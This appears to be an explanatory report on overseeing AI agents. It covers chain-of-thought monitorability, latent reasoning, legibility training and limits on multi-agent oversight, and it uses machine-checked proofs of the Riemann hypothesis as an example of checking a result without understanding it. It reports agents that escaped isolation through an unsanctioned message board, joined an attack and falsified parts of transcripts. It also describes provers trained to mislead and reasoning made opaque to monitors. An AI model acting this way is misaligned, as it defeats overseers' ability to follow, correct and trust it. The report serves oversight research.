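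A large model might have 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and a small one 25 billion. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the large model uses about 200 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens. If the small model needs 8,000 tokens to do as well, it uses about 400 trillion, or twice as many.

The monitor also has more to read. If it also has 25 billion parameters, reading the longer text takes about 400 trillion operations, compared with 50 trillion for the shorter one. The total more than triples, from 250 trillion to 800 trillion. These figures are invented, and the real ratio would depend on the models and the task.

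The difference would affect human reviewers more than it would affect a data centre. At 238 words a minute and about three words for every four tokens, a person takes about three minutes to read 1,000 tokens and 25 minutes to read 8,000. The switch therefore suits a system in which an AI monitor reads nearly everything and people read very little. If people do the reading, more informative reasoning could still take longer to read than the budget allows.

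Developers can switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer only if that model can do the task. A developer who needs the largest model at its highest reasoning effort doesn't have this option. The evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI's 2025 models. But the choice is easy to reverse, because developers choose the model size and reasoning effort when they deploy a system. They can pay for longer reasoning on dangerous tasks and save money on the rest.

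Commercial pressure usually favors shorter reasoning. Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers may add a penalty for length during training, and Guan and colleagues list such penalties among the reasons monitorability might decline. For some developers, keeping the reasoning readable would mean giving up a saving every time the model is used.

### Making answers easy to check

A reviewer may see only the agent's final answer and its explanation. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured what is lost by making these easy to check, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

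Training a model only to get answers right, with no reward for clarity, made it more accurate. But people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging its solutions as when judging less heavily optimised ones.

The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, alongside a much smaller model, called the verifier. Training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers.
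2. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for solutions that were correct and that the verifier found convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earned rewards for solutions that were incorrect but that the verifier found convincing.
4. The verifier trained again with the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

Without the sneaky prover, the helpful one could have learned to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Each round removed some of those weaknesses, so clear, correct reasoning became a better way to convince the verifier. Over the rounds, hurried human readers also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training had used a small model in their place.

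The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The researchers called the missing half a "legibility tax". Whether legibility is worth this loss depends partly on whether anyone reviews the answers. Suppose one model solves 80 of 100 problems and a more legible one solves 70. Reviewers misjudge 20% of the first model's answers and 10% of the second's, so they accept 64 correct and 4 incorrect answers from the first, and 63 correct and 3 incorrect answers from the second. In this invented example, better review makes up for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Without review, the more legible model would provide 10 fewer correct answers.

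The experiment is old, and it used school mathematics, which is unusually suitable because every answer is known. Developers would need another way to train the verifier for tasks without known answers, where overseers most need help. As training went on, people also got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so a side effect of the method was a model that was better at misleading them.

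Training the final answer to be checkable does not break Baker and colleagues' rule, but it may still make the reasoning less informative. Drori and colleagues reported in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) that penalising only the output can have this effect. A model that learns to write acceptable answers may also start writing reasoning that looks acceptable.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

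All these costs depend on the model having to write its reasoning down. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each using the results of the one before, and then chooses a token. To continue a calculation beyond the last layer, it must write tokens and read them back. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the steps of a hard mathematics problem.

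In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers, rather than text, back into itself, so an overseer sees only a long list of numbers. This can be more efficient because text carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A model that holds 4,096 numbers for each token, at 16 bits each, could pass on 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. It wouldn't use all of that capacity, but it would no longer have to reduce each intermediate result to a single token.

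Opaque serial depth measures how much reasoning of this kind a design allows. It counts the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. Consider an agent planning a journey:

1. A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes, so it arrives at 12:15.
2. Changing platforms takes 20 minutes, so the traveller is ready at 12:35.
3. The next train leaves at 12:50.
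4. It takes 45 minutes and arrives at 13:35.

Every step needs the result of the one before. If the agent writes down the time after each step, the longest unwritten chain is one step. If it writes down only 12:35 and 13:35, the longest chain is two steps, and if it writes down only the arrival time, the longest chain is four. Working out three alternative journeys at once would triple the amount of calculation, but the longest chain would still be four steps because no journey depends on another. The measure therefore reflects the length of a hidden chain of reasoning, which matters for planning, rather than the total amount of hidden work.

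Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the measure in 2026, and Redwood Research has since published detailed rules for calculating it. For a standard model, the depth is roughly:

layers × (4 × log₂(width) + log₂(text length) + 17)

Width is the amount of numbers the model holds for each token, and text length is measured in tokens. Both logarithms round up to whole numbers. With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. The formula gives very different results for different changes to the design:

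| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 60 × 82 | 4,920 |
| The same model with twice the width | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Looped model that runs its layers four times per token | 4 × 4,920 | 19,680 |
| Model that takes 1,000 latent steps | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

Writing more text doesn't add to the depth of a model's hidden computation, because each token interrupts the hidden chain. Making the model wider adds little. A looped model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before choosing a token, so its depth grows in proportion to the number of loops. Latent reasoning adds depth with every step.

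Redwood Research found that no openly available model with written reasoning exceeded a depth of 17,000, and that depth had grown little in recent years. Developers have made their models reason for longer mainly by having them write more. Even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth under the older approach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has defended GPT-6 Astra by saying that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

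A developer can calculate the depth before training a model, whereas monitorability tests require a finished one, so depth could serve as a design limit. But low depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. Redwood Research's rules count text as readable if the model was first trained on human-readable material, even if later training has made its reasoning garbled. The rules do not count invented tokens or blends of several tokens as readable, since these never had an ordinary meaning.

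Depth figures are also misleading for some architectures. Redwood Research attributes the high depth of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition of depth, because the extra depth comes from long chains of very small calculations. It considers the extra depth of Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, a more genuine concern.

How much capability a developer gives up by staying with written reasoning is unknown. Hashim reports that looping is commercially valuable because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A developer who rejects it may need a larger model or longer written reasoning to get the same results. Developers and their critics argue about this loss, but neither side has shown how large it is, and no published comparison appears to have measured it for frontier models.

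### OpenAI's forecast

Even developers who stay with written reasoning may see it become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examines pre-training, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. It tracks monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

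Pre-training affects the first measure through perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training were better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture had the same effect. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers took these results to indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

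A developer can stop grading the chain of thought and still build a better model. But the main aim of pre-training is to lower perplexity. If lower perplexity also reduces a model's need to write out its reasoning, then preserving monitorability would mean accepting a model that is worse at predicting text and probably less capable at everything else.

Independent evidence supports this. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled results showing a strong correlation between the perplexity of pre-trained models and how much their finished versions could do without written reasoning. draganover asks all leading developers to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. If it is stable, developers could use it to estimate early in a model's development how much reasoning the model will be able to hide. The correlation can't fully separate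 the effect of perplexity from that of other things that improved at the same time, such as training methods and data, but a better predictor of text would plausibly need to do more computation before each token.

The forecast is less certain than the measurements behind it, because both measures describe what a model can do, which may differ from what it will do. A model might reason openly on a dangerous task even if it could manage without, just as a person who can multiply two-digit numbers mentally may still write down the working when asked. OpenAI has described its tests of control over the chain of thought as practical proxies. Telling models that someone was monitoring them slightly increased this control. Instructions optimised to bring out more control worked on the types of request used to develop them but generalised poorly to new ones, which suggests that the skill was still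 fairly inconsistent in the models tested.

The forecast also leaves open how fast the change will be. A developer whose monitors work well today could adapt to a gradual loss, for example by lengthening the reasoning or adding other checks. A sudden loss with one new model would leave much less time to adapt. The decline between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra was large for a single step.

### Training that makes reasoning more informative

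Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale they tested. This is compatible with OpenAI's later finding about control, since a model can gain control over its reasoning without using that control to leave things out.

In some smaller models, reinforcement learning has even raised monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed two models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, through 800 steps of training that rewarded only correct answers and formatting. On the product score, where 1 is perfect, the best result in the first 300 steps was 0.06 to 0.17 higher than at the start, depending on the training data. Over the remaining steps, the further change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. Comparing the starting point with the best later result overstates the early gains somewhat, because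 random variation alone will produce some good results.

The training data made a large difference to monitorability. Exercises in following detailed instructions gave the largest early gain, and science problems gave the smallest. Science problems also reduced the larger model's monitorability on several tests. When the researchers trained the models on other subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction-following exercises for another 600, the smaller model's best score was 0.566, compared with 0.420 for training without those exercises. The larger model's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542.

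Calling this "free" is a slight overstatement, because the extra 600 steps take computing power, and training on instructions alone was the main case in which the models' general ability did not keep improving. Allowing longer reasoning during training also raised performance but could reduce the gain in monitorability. This qualifies the finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because it suggests that how a model learned to reason matters as well as how much it writes.

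The researchers linked the gains to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to heavier reliance on written reasoning. A model that pays more attention to a hint in the prompt may mention it more often, which helps a monitor in a test built around hints but might do little to reveal a plan the model formed on its own. Both models are tiny by current standards, and monitorability was lower on harder problems, so the result is weak evidence about agents near the frontier.

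In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) take a more direct approach, adding a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. For example, if four answers seem equally likely beforehand and the reasoning narrows them to two equally likely ones, uncertainty falls from two bits to one, so the reasoning supplied one bit. The method needs no monitor and no examples labelled as good or bad.

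The method improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less informative, through compression, training against a monitor, and training on artificial documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was still intact. A developer might therefore be able to repair some of the damage from an accident like Google's instead of discarding the model.

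This approach rewards the chain of thought, which Baker and colleagues advised against. Its defence is that the agent gains nothing by satisfying a monitor, since no monitor takes part. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without explaining it. If a chain of thought consisted only of "the answer will be D", it would remove all uncertainty about the output, but a monitor still could not tell whether the agent chose D because of the evidence or a professor's hint.

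## How many agents can work together before overseers lose track?

Readable reasoning helps an overseer follow a single agent. In a group, one agent can act on an idea that started with another, and the work of tracing these influences can grow much faster than the number of agents.

### Pairs, links and review time

If every agent can communicate with every other, the number of possible pairs among n agents is:

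n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten agents can form 45 different pairs and 1,200 agents can form 719,400, so having 120 times as many agents means almost 16,000 times as many possible pairs.

Suppose the reviewer with 360 attentive minutes a day needs 12 minutes to judge each agent's own work and 2 minutes for each link (a pair of agents that exchange messages). Ten agents that all talk to each other have 45 links, so reviewing them takes 10 × 12 + 45 × 2 = 210 minutes. If nine of them talk only to the tenth, which acts as coordinator, there are 9 links and the review takes 138 minutes. The last column of the table is for the case where the messages are hard to read and each link takes 10 minutes.

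| Arrangement | Links among 10 agents | Most agents the reviewer can follow, at 2 minutes a link | At 10 minutes a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent works alone | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| All communicate only with a coordinator | 9 | 25 | 16 |
| All communicate with each other | 45 | 14 | 7 |

Real agents seldom use every link, so the number of pairs is an upper limit. The figures are invented, but they show which design choices help. Using fewer agents reduces both kinds of work. Fixed channels and a single coordinator reduce the number of links, and messages in plain language reduce the time an overseer spends on each one. A shared log lets the overseer find and search messages in one place, though there are just as many to read.

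*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents that work together tend to drift towards more compact formats. Keeping them to ordinary sentences gives up some of that efficiency, and the loss grows with the size of the group. If one agent posts a 200-token message that 1,199 others read, they process about 240,000 tokens in total. A 40-token version in private shorthand would take about 48,000. The incentive to compress is therefore strongest in the largest groups, which are already the hardest to follow. Agents that exchanged their internal numbers directly, the equivalent of latent reasoning, could save even more, but the overseer would have nothing to read.

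An organisation can limit only the agents it governs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. In an open environment, a company could limit itself to five agents, and those five could still interact with thousands belonging to others.

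### The scale of the Hugging Face incident

Fixed channels save review time only if agents keep to them. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI intended every agent to work in isolation. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

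At one minute per message or file, one person would need 1,167 hours to read them all, or 194 of the example reviewer's days. Keeping up as they appeared would have taken about 39 such reviewers, who would have had no time left to review the agents' own reasoning and actions. There was still less than one message or file for every ten possible pairs of agents, so the number of pairs greatly overstates how much there was to read. But any agent could read what any other had posted, and an overseer would have had to work out which messages had changed what other agents did.

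The investigators had difficulty with this even afterwards. Two worked for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. They received roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity. At first they thought the name of one of the main organisers referred to a phase of a project, and they did not discover the mistake until their third visit.

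That organiser was an agent, and no person had appointed it. A coordinator makes a group easier to oversee only if the overseer knows which agent it is. When active, the organiser sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work from the organiser directly or indirectly.

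Shared logs have a similar weakness. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Overseers can rely on a log only if the agents it covers can't alter it.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The 1,200 agents had formed a group that nobody designed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied small teams with assigned roles and found that these too could act less safely than a single agent using the same model.

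Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the task into eight parts and gave one to each programmer. The programmers could not message each other, so the team had only eight communication links out of a possible 36, which should make it fairly easy to oversee.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other.

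Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or from how the same team behaved on another task.

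Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who may each leave it to someone else to help in an emergency. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Some treated it as another agent's job.

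The researchers compared runs statistically to see how much of the gap between teams and single agents diffusion of responsibility explained. Across the five models, single agents caught a share of cases about 24 percentage points higher than teams did. The difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence for their explanation, although they observed these behaviours instead of assigning them, and an AI model labelled them. The explanation fits the news task less well. Diffusion of responsibility appeared there too, but it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

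The researchers tried several changes to the team. The figures below are for the sepsis task, averaged over the models:

| Change to the team | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +13 points, which could be chance |
| Safety document, written by the manager before dividing the work | +15 points |
| Safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it | +26 points |
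| Safety lead and safety document | +32 points |

Having separate agents, fellow programmers or the manager review agents' work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The lead worked better, apparently because one agent had both the duty to look at the whole system and the authority to change it. The document seems to have worked instead by making agents more cautious within their own parts.

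The same remedies generally helped in a third set of tasks, in which teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically questionable clients. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently. The study also uses the single agent's choice as the standard, although no program could have met both goals in the main tasks.

The results also matter for human overseers. A reviewer who checks eight parts separately could approve each one without noticing that the assembled program sends sick patients home. Someone has to review the whole, which takes time that the formula for pairs leaves out. A safety lead might make this easier by giving the overseer one agent to question about the whole system, but the experiments measured how safe the teams' work was and didn't require anyone to follow what the teams were doing.

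### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead examined agents that each act for a different person but draw on the same limited resource. The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one coordinator serving everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others.

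In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, teams that could communicate scored 30%, and silent teams scored 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the scores were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With Sonnet 5, that means about 2.6 active agents in a team of 4 and 1.6 in a team of 16. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain all of the fall. Either way, the number of agents in a team was a poor guide to how much activity an overseer would have had to review.

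Adding a team lead improved the results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the single coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In a related setting, where four people's agents competed to get software fixes accepted before a deadline, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority.

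Cutting or recording communication can have quite different effects, as the other two settings show. In a simulated clinic, 17 to 52 agents tried to get urgent appointments for their patients, and all of them could read shared patient notes. For most models, teams did at least as well without direct messages as with them. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. The shared notes thus replaced many private channels, which would also leave an overseer less to read. The computing setting had no such notes, and teams that could not communicate achieved almost nothing.

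In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it reached that agent's working text before the order in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. An overseer reading the message log would have seen that the request was sent and might reasonably have assumed that the agent took it into account.

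Paliskara and colleagues then reran cases that had failed. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 45.5% of cases when they just tried again, 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1% when an agent could not place the order until it had read its messages. A team lead helps when nobody is setting priorities but does little when the problem is an unread message. A single coordinator acting for everybody has no messages from other agents to miss, and it honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

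Agents can also coordinate badly even when they all read the same record. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. Nine agents had the same evidence that A was working again, and they could have completed eight jobs by splitting between the services. When all nine chose A, each had used the evidence sensibly, but B went unused and the group did worse than it would have by choosing at random with optimal probabilities. An overseer checking the nine decisions one at a time would probably have approved them all.

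### Proposals to cap swarms

Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks agents need a person watching them to ensure good behaviour, and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He believes no person or group of people could keep track of more. He points to the Hugging Face incident and several other break-ins by OpenAI's agents, but gives no data to support the number.

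Davenport contrasts his proposal with a September 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. The paper draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people govern shared resources, and treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for success. By Davenport's account, the paper relies on agents to monitor each other, and its researchers admit that achieving this is an important unsolved problem. Davenport would instead keep groups of agents small enough for people to monitor.

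The team studies give some reason to doubt mutual monitoring, at least in its simplest form. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, having agents review each other's work did not reliably make it safer, and giving responsibility to one agent worked better than spreading it across the team. Agents trained or equipped specifically as monitors might do better. People would still have to oversee those monitors, but they would have far fewer messages to read.

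A cap would also prevent some impressive work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Nobody knows whether nine agents could have done it with more time. The same project illustrates Davenport's concern, because OpenAI could not fully account for how the agents had reached the proof. It said afterwards that it could not rule out that they had accessed data from a researcher who was close to a solution.

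On ordinary tasks, a developer would probably lose much less from a cap. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which a single agent often matched a team of identical agents, and a comparison of 260 configurations in which coordination reduced accuracy on sequential tasks. They also cite evidence that teams can be more effective than individual agents at simulated consulting and software work, though less aligned with what people want. A developer would lose most on work that divides into many parts that agents can do at the same time.

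Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to organise agents much as managers organise staff, but now thinks models are learning to do this themselves. The organiser in the Hugging Face incident directed hundreds of agents without any structure from people, which supports his view. But people may not be able to follow a structure that agents choose because it works well. If Mollick is right, keeping fixed channels and a known coordinator will increasingly mean turning down a more effective arrangement.

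Lawmakers would have to decide what to count. OpenAI meant its 1,200 agents to work separately, so a limit of ten agents per team would have treated each as a team of one and permitted them all. To cover them, a cap would have to count every agent that could reach the others, including by routes the developer did not intend. Companies could also stay under a cap by splitting a swarm into many small teams that exchange finished work, or by giving one agent a much longer task.

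Existing law offers little help with this. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it and fairly stable risks afterwards. A group whose agents can start further agents, or find unexpected ways to communicate, fits neither assumption.

### Time spent managing agents

Without a cap, people's attention may limit how much agents do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

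Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. The Korean summary puts the increase in meta-work's share at 10% to 22%.

More than a doubling is a sign that supervision is taking a growing share of people's effort, but it doesn't show whether they are supervising well. Some of the increase may be worthwhile, since a tool that makes agents easier to follow can save time later. If the increase comes mostly from people struggling to keep up, adding agents will bring less and less benefit.

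*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude came from agents waiting for human input. The Korean summary makes a stronger claim, that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for it. In either case, the waiting limits how far agents can get ahead of the people supervising them. Nobody planned this limit, and managers have an obvious reason to remove it, because the company could get more from its agents by letting them continue without an answer.

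### Evidence for a particular number

None of this research establishes how many agents an overseer can follow. Davenport's figure of ten is a judgement. Fan-out reflects only how many agents people keep busy, as does Long and colleagues' finding that most of their developers ran two to four sessions. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with nine in their main experiments and tested no numbers in between. Paliskara and colleagues varied team size from 4 to 16, but they measured what the teams achieved, not whether an overseer could follow them.

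Other thresholds concern agreement among the agents. A Thomson Reuters article describes a game in which agents must work out together which country's flag they are seeing. A group of 16 recognised the French flag, while a group of 64 split between France and Peru. The article explains that agents in a large group mostly talk to those that already agree with them. A person might find the divided group easier to follow than the united one, since open disagreement shows where to look.

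The number of agents a person can oversee depends on how much the agents influence each other, how readable their messages are and how much harm one missed error can do, so there is probably no universal limit. One person could probably oversee 100 agents that each check the spelling of a different document, because the agents don't interact and errors are easy to see. But five agents that rewrite parts of the same payment system could be too many for that person.

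An organisation could measure the limit for its own agents by planting errors in their work. It would give the same type of task to teams of, say, 3, 6, 12 and 24 agents and keep the overseer's time constant. Some of the errors would have to be mismatches between different agents' work, such as two parts of a program that are each correct but use different units. The limit for that type of work would be the largest team whose errors the overseer still catches at the required rate. Testing all four sizes with 72 planted errors each, as in the earlier example, would take 288 errors, which is a lot of work for a person but a small test for an AI monitor.

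## When can a complex result be checked without being understood?

Overseers can sometimes check an agent's result without following the work that produced it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how the numbers were found. An enormous piece of work can therefore fit the review budget if its check is short. This is the best argument against limiting complexity. Limits on plans, reasoning and numbers of agents are based on the assumption that overseers have to follow the work to judge it. If they only have to check the result, a developer who keeps the work simple gives up capability without improving oversight.

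### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, which mathematicians use to study the distribution of prime numbers:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

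The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge released takes up 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, though the statement it proves fits on one line. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Reading it once at ten lines a minute, 360 minutes a day, would take about 4,700 days. Only one file contained any comments, and Alpöge published no written explanation. He first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a joke and corrected it to 60,000, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

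The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certification followed four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
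2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the checker?

Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib, all without anyone needing to follow the argument.

People could read another proof released the same day, but they could not rely on it as they could on Alpöge's unreadable one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes this other proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it appeared online, several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

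### What people still had to examine

People had to check that the formal statement was the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks correct but also allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited the statement to even powers, a computer would accept a proof of it, but the proof would establish much less than its readers thought.

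Human experts had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in July 2025 in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument. The statement also depends on definitions, especially that of the zeta function, and if a definition had been wrong, the theorem would have been about something else. Mathlib's definitions are fairly safe to rely on because people constantly check and use them. The library has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

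Other results lack this advantage. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them new. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily have assumed this.

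The checker needs examining as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a flaw that let Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean's developers have since patched it. The certification therefore used several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept an invalid proof. An error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past all of the checkers.

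The mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he objects that doing so is basically an appeal to authority. Most people do have to take the checkers on trust. But the checkers are a few programs that specialists have studied closely, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the checks, so relying on the checkers takes much less trust than accepting 17 million lines because their author vouches for them.

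### What a shorter proof adds

On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten proof in two editions: a compact one of about 76,000 lines, and a readable one of about 300,000 lines with documentation and a guide to its structure. Rubinstein found that the statements were identical to the originals and that the compact edition passed every check.

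The new version is much easier to check, though it doesn't make the theorem any more certain. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new one takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib installed, so far more people can repeat the check. A person could also conceivably read the proof. At ten lines a minute, the compact edition would take 21 days and the readable one 83, although the longer edition is probably easier to understand. When Sernau released them, no mathematician had read all of either edition.

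Others had tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorem did not use, but had removed at most about 8%. Sernau expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it across the boundaries between files, then divided it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. So nearly all of the original's length was unnecessary, as Alpöge himself had suspected.

The case against limits is stronger when a developer can let an agent produce something unreadable, ask for a simpler version afterwards, and have a computer confirm that the simpler version proves the same thing. If a computer can't confirm that, somebody has to judge whether the simplification left out anything important.

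### Exact specifications and trusted checkers

A specification describes what a result has to achieve. The check on the Riemann proof worked because the specification was exact enough that any proposed proof either met it or did not, and because people had good reason to trust the checker.

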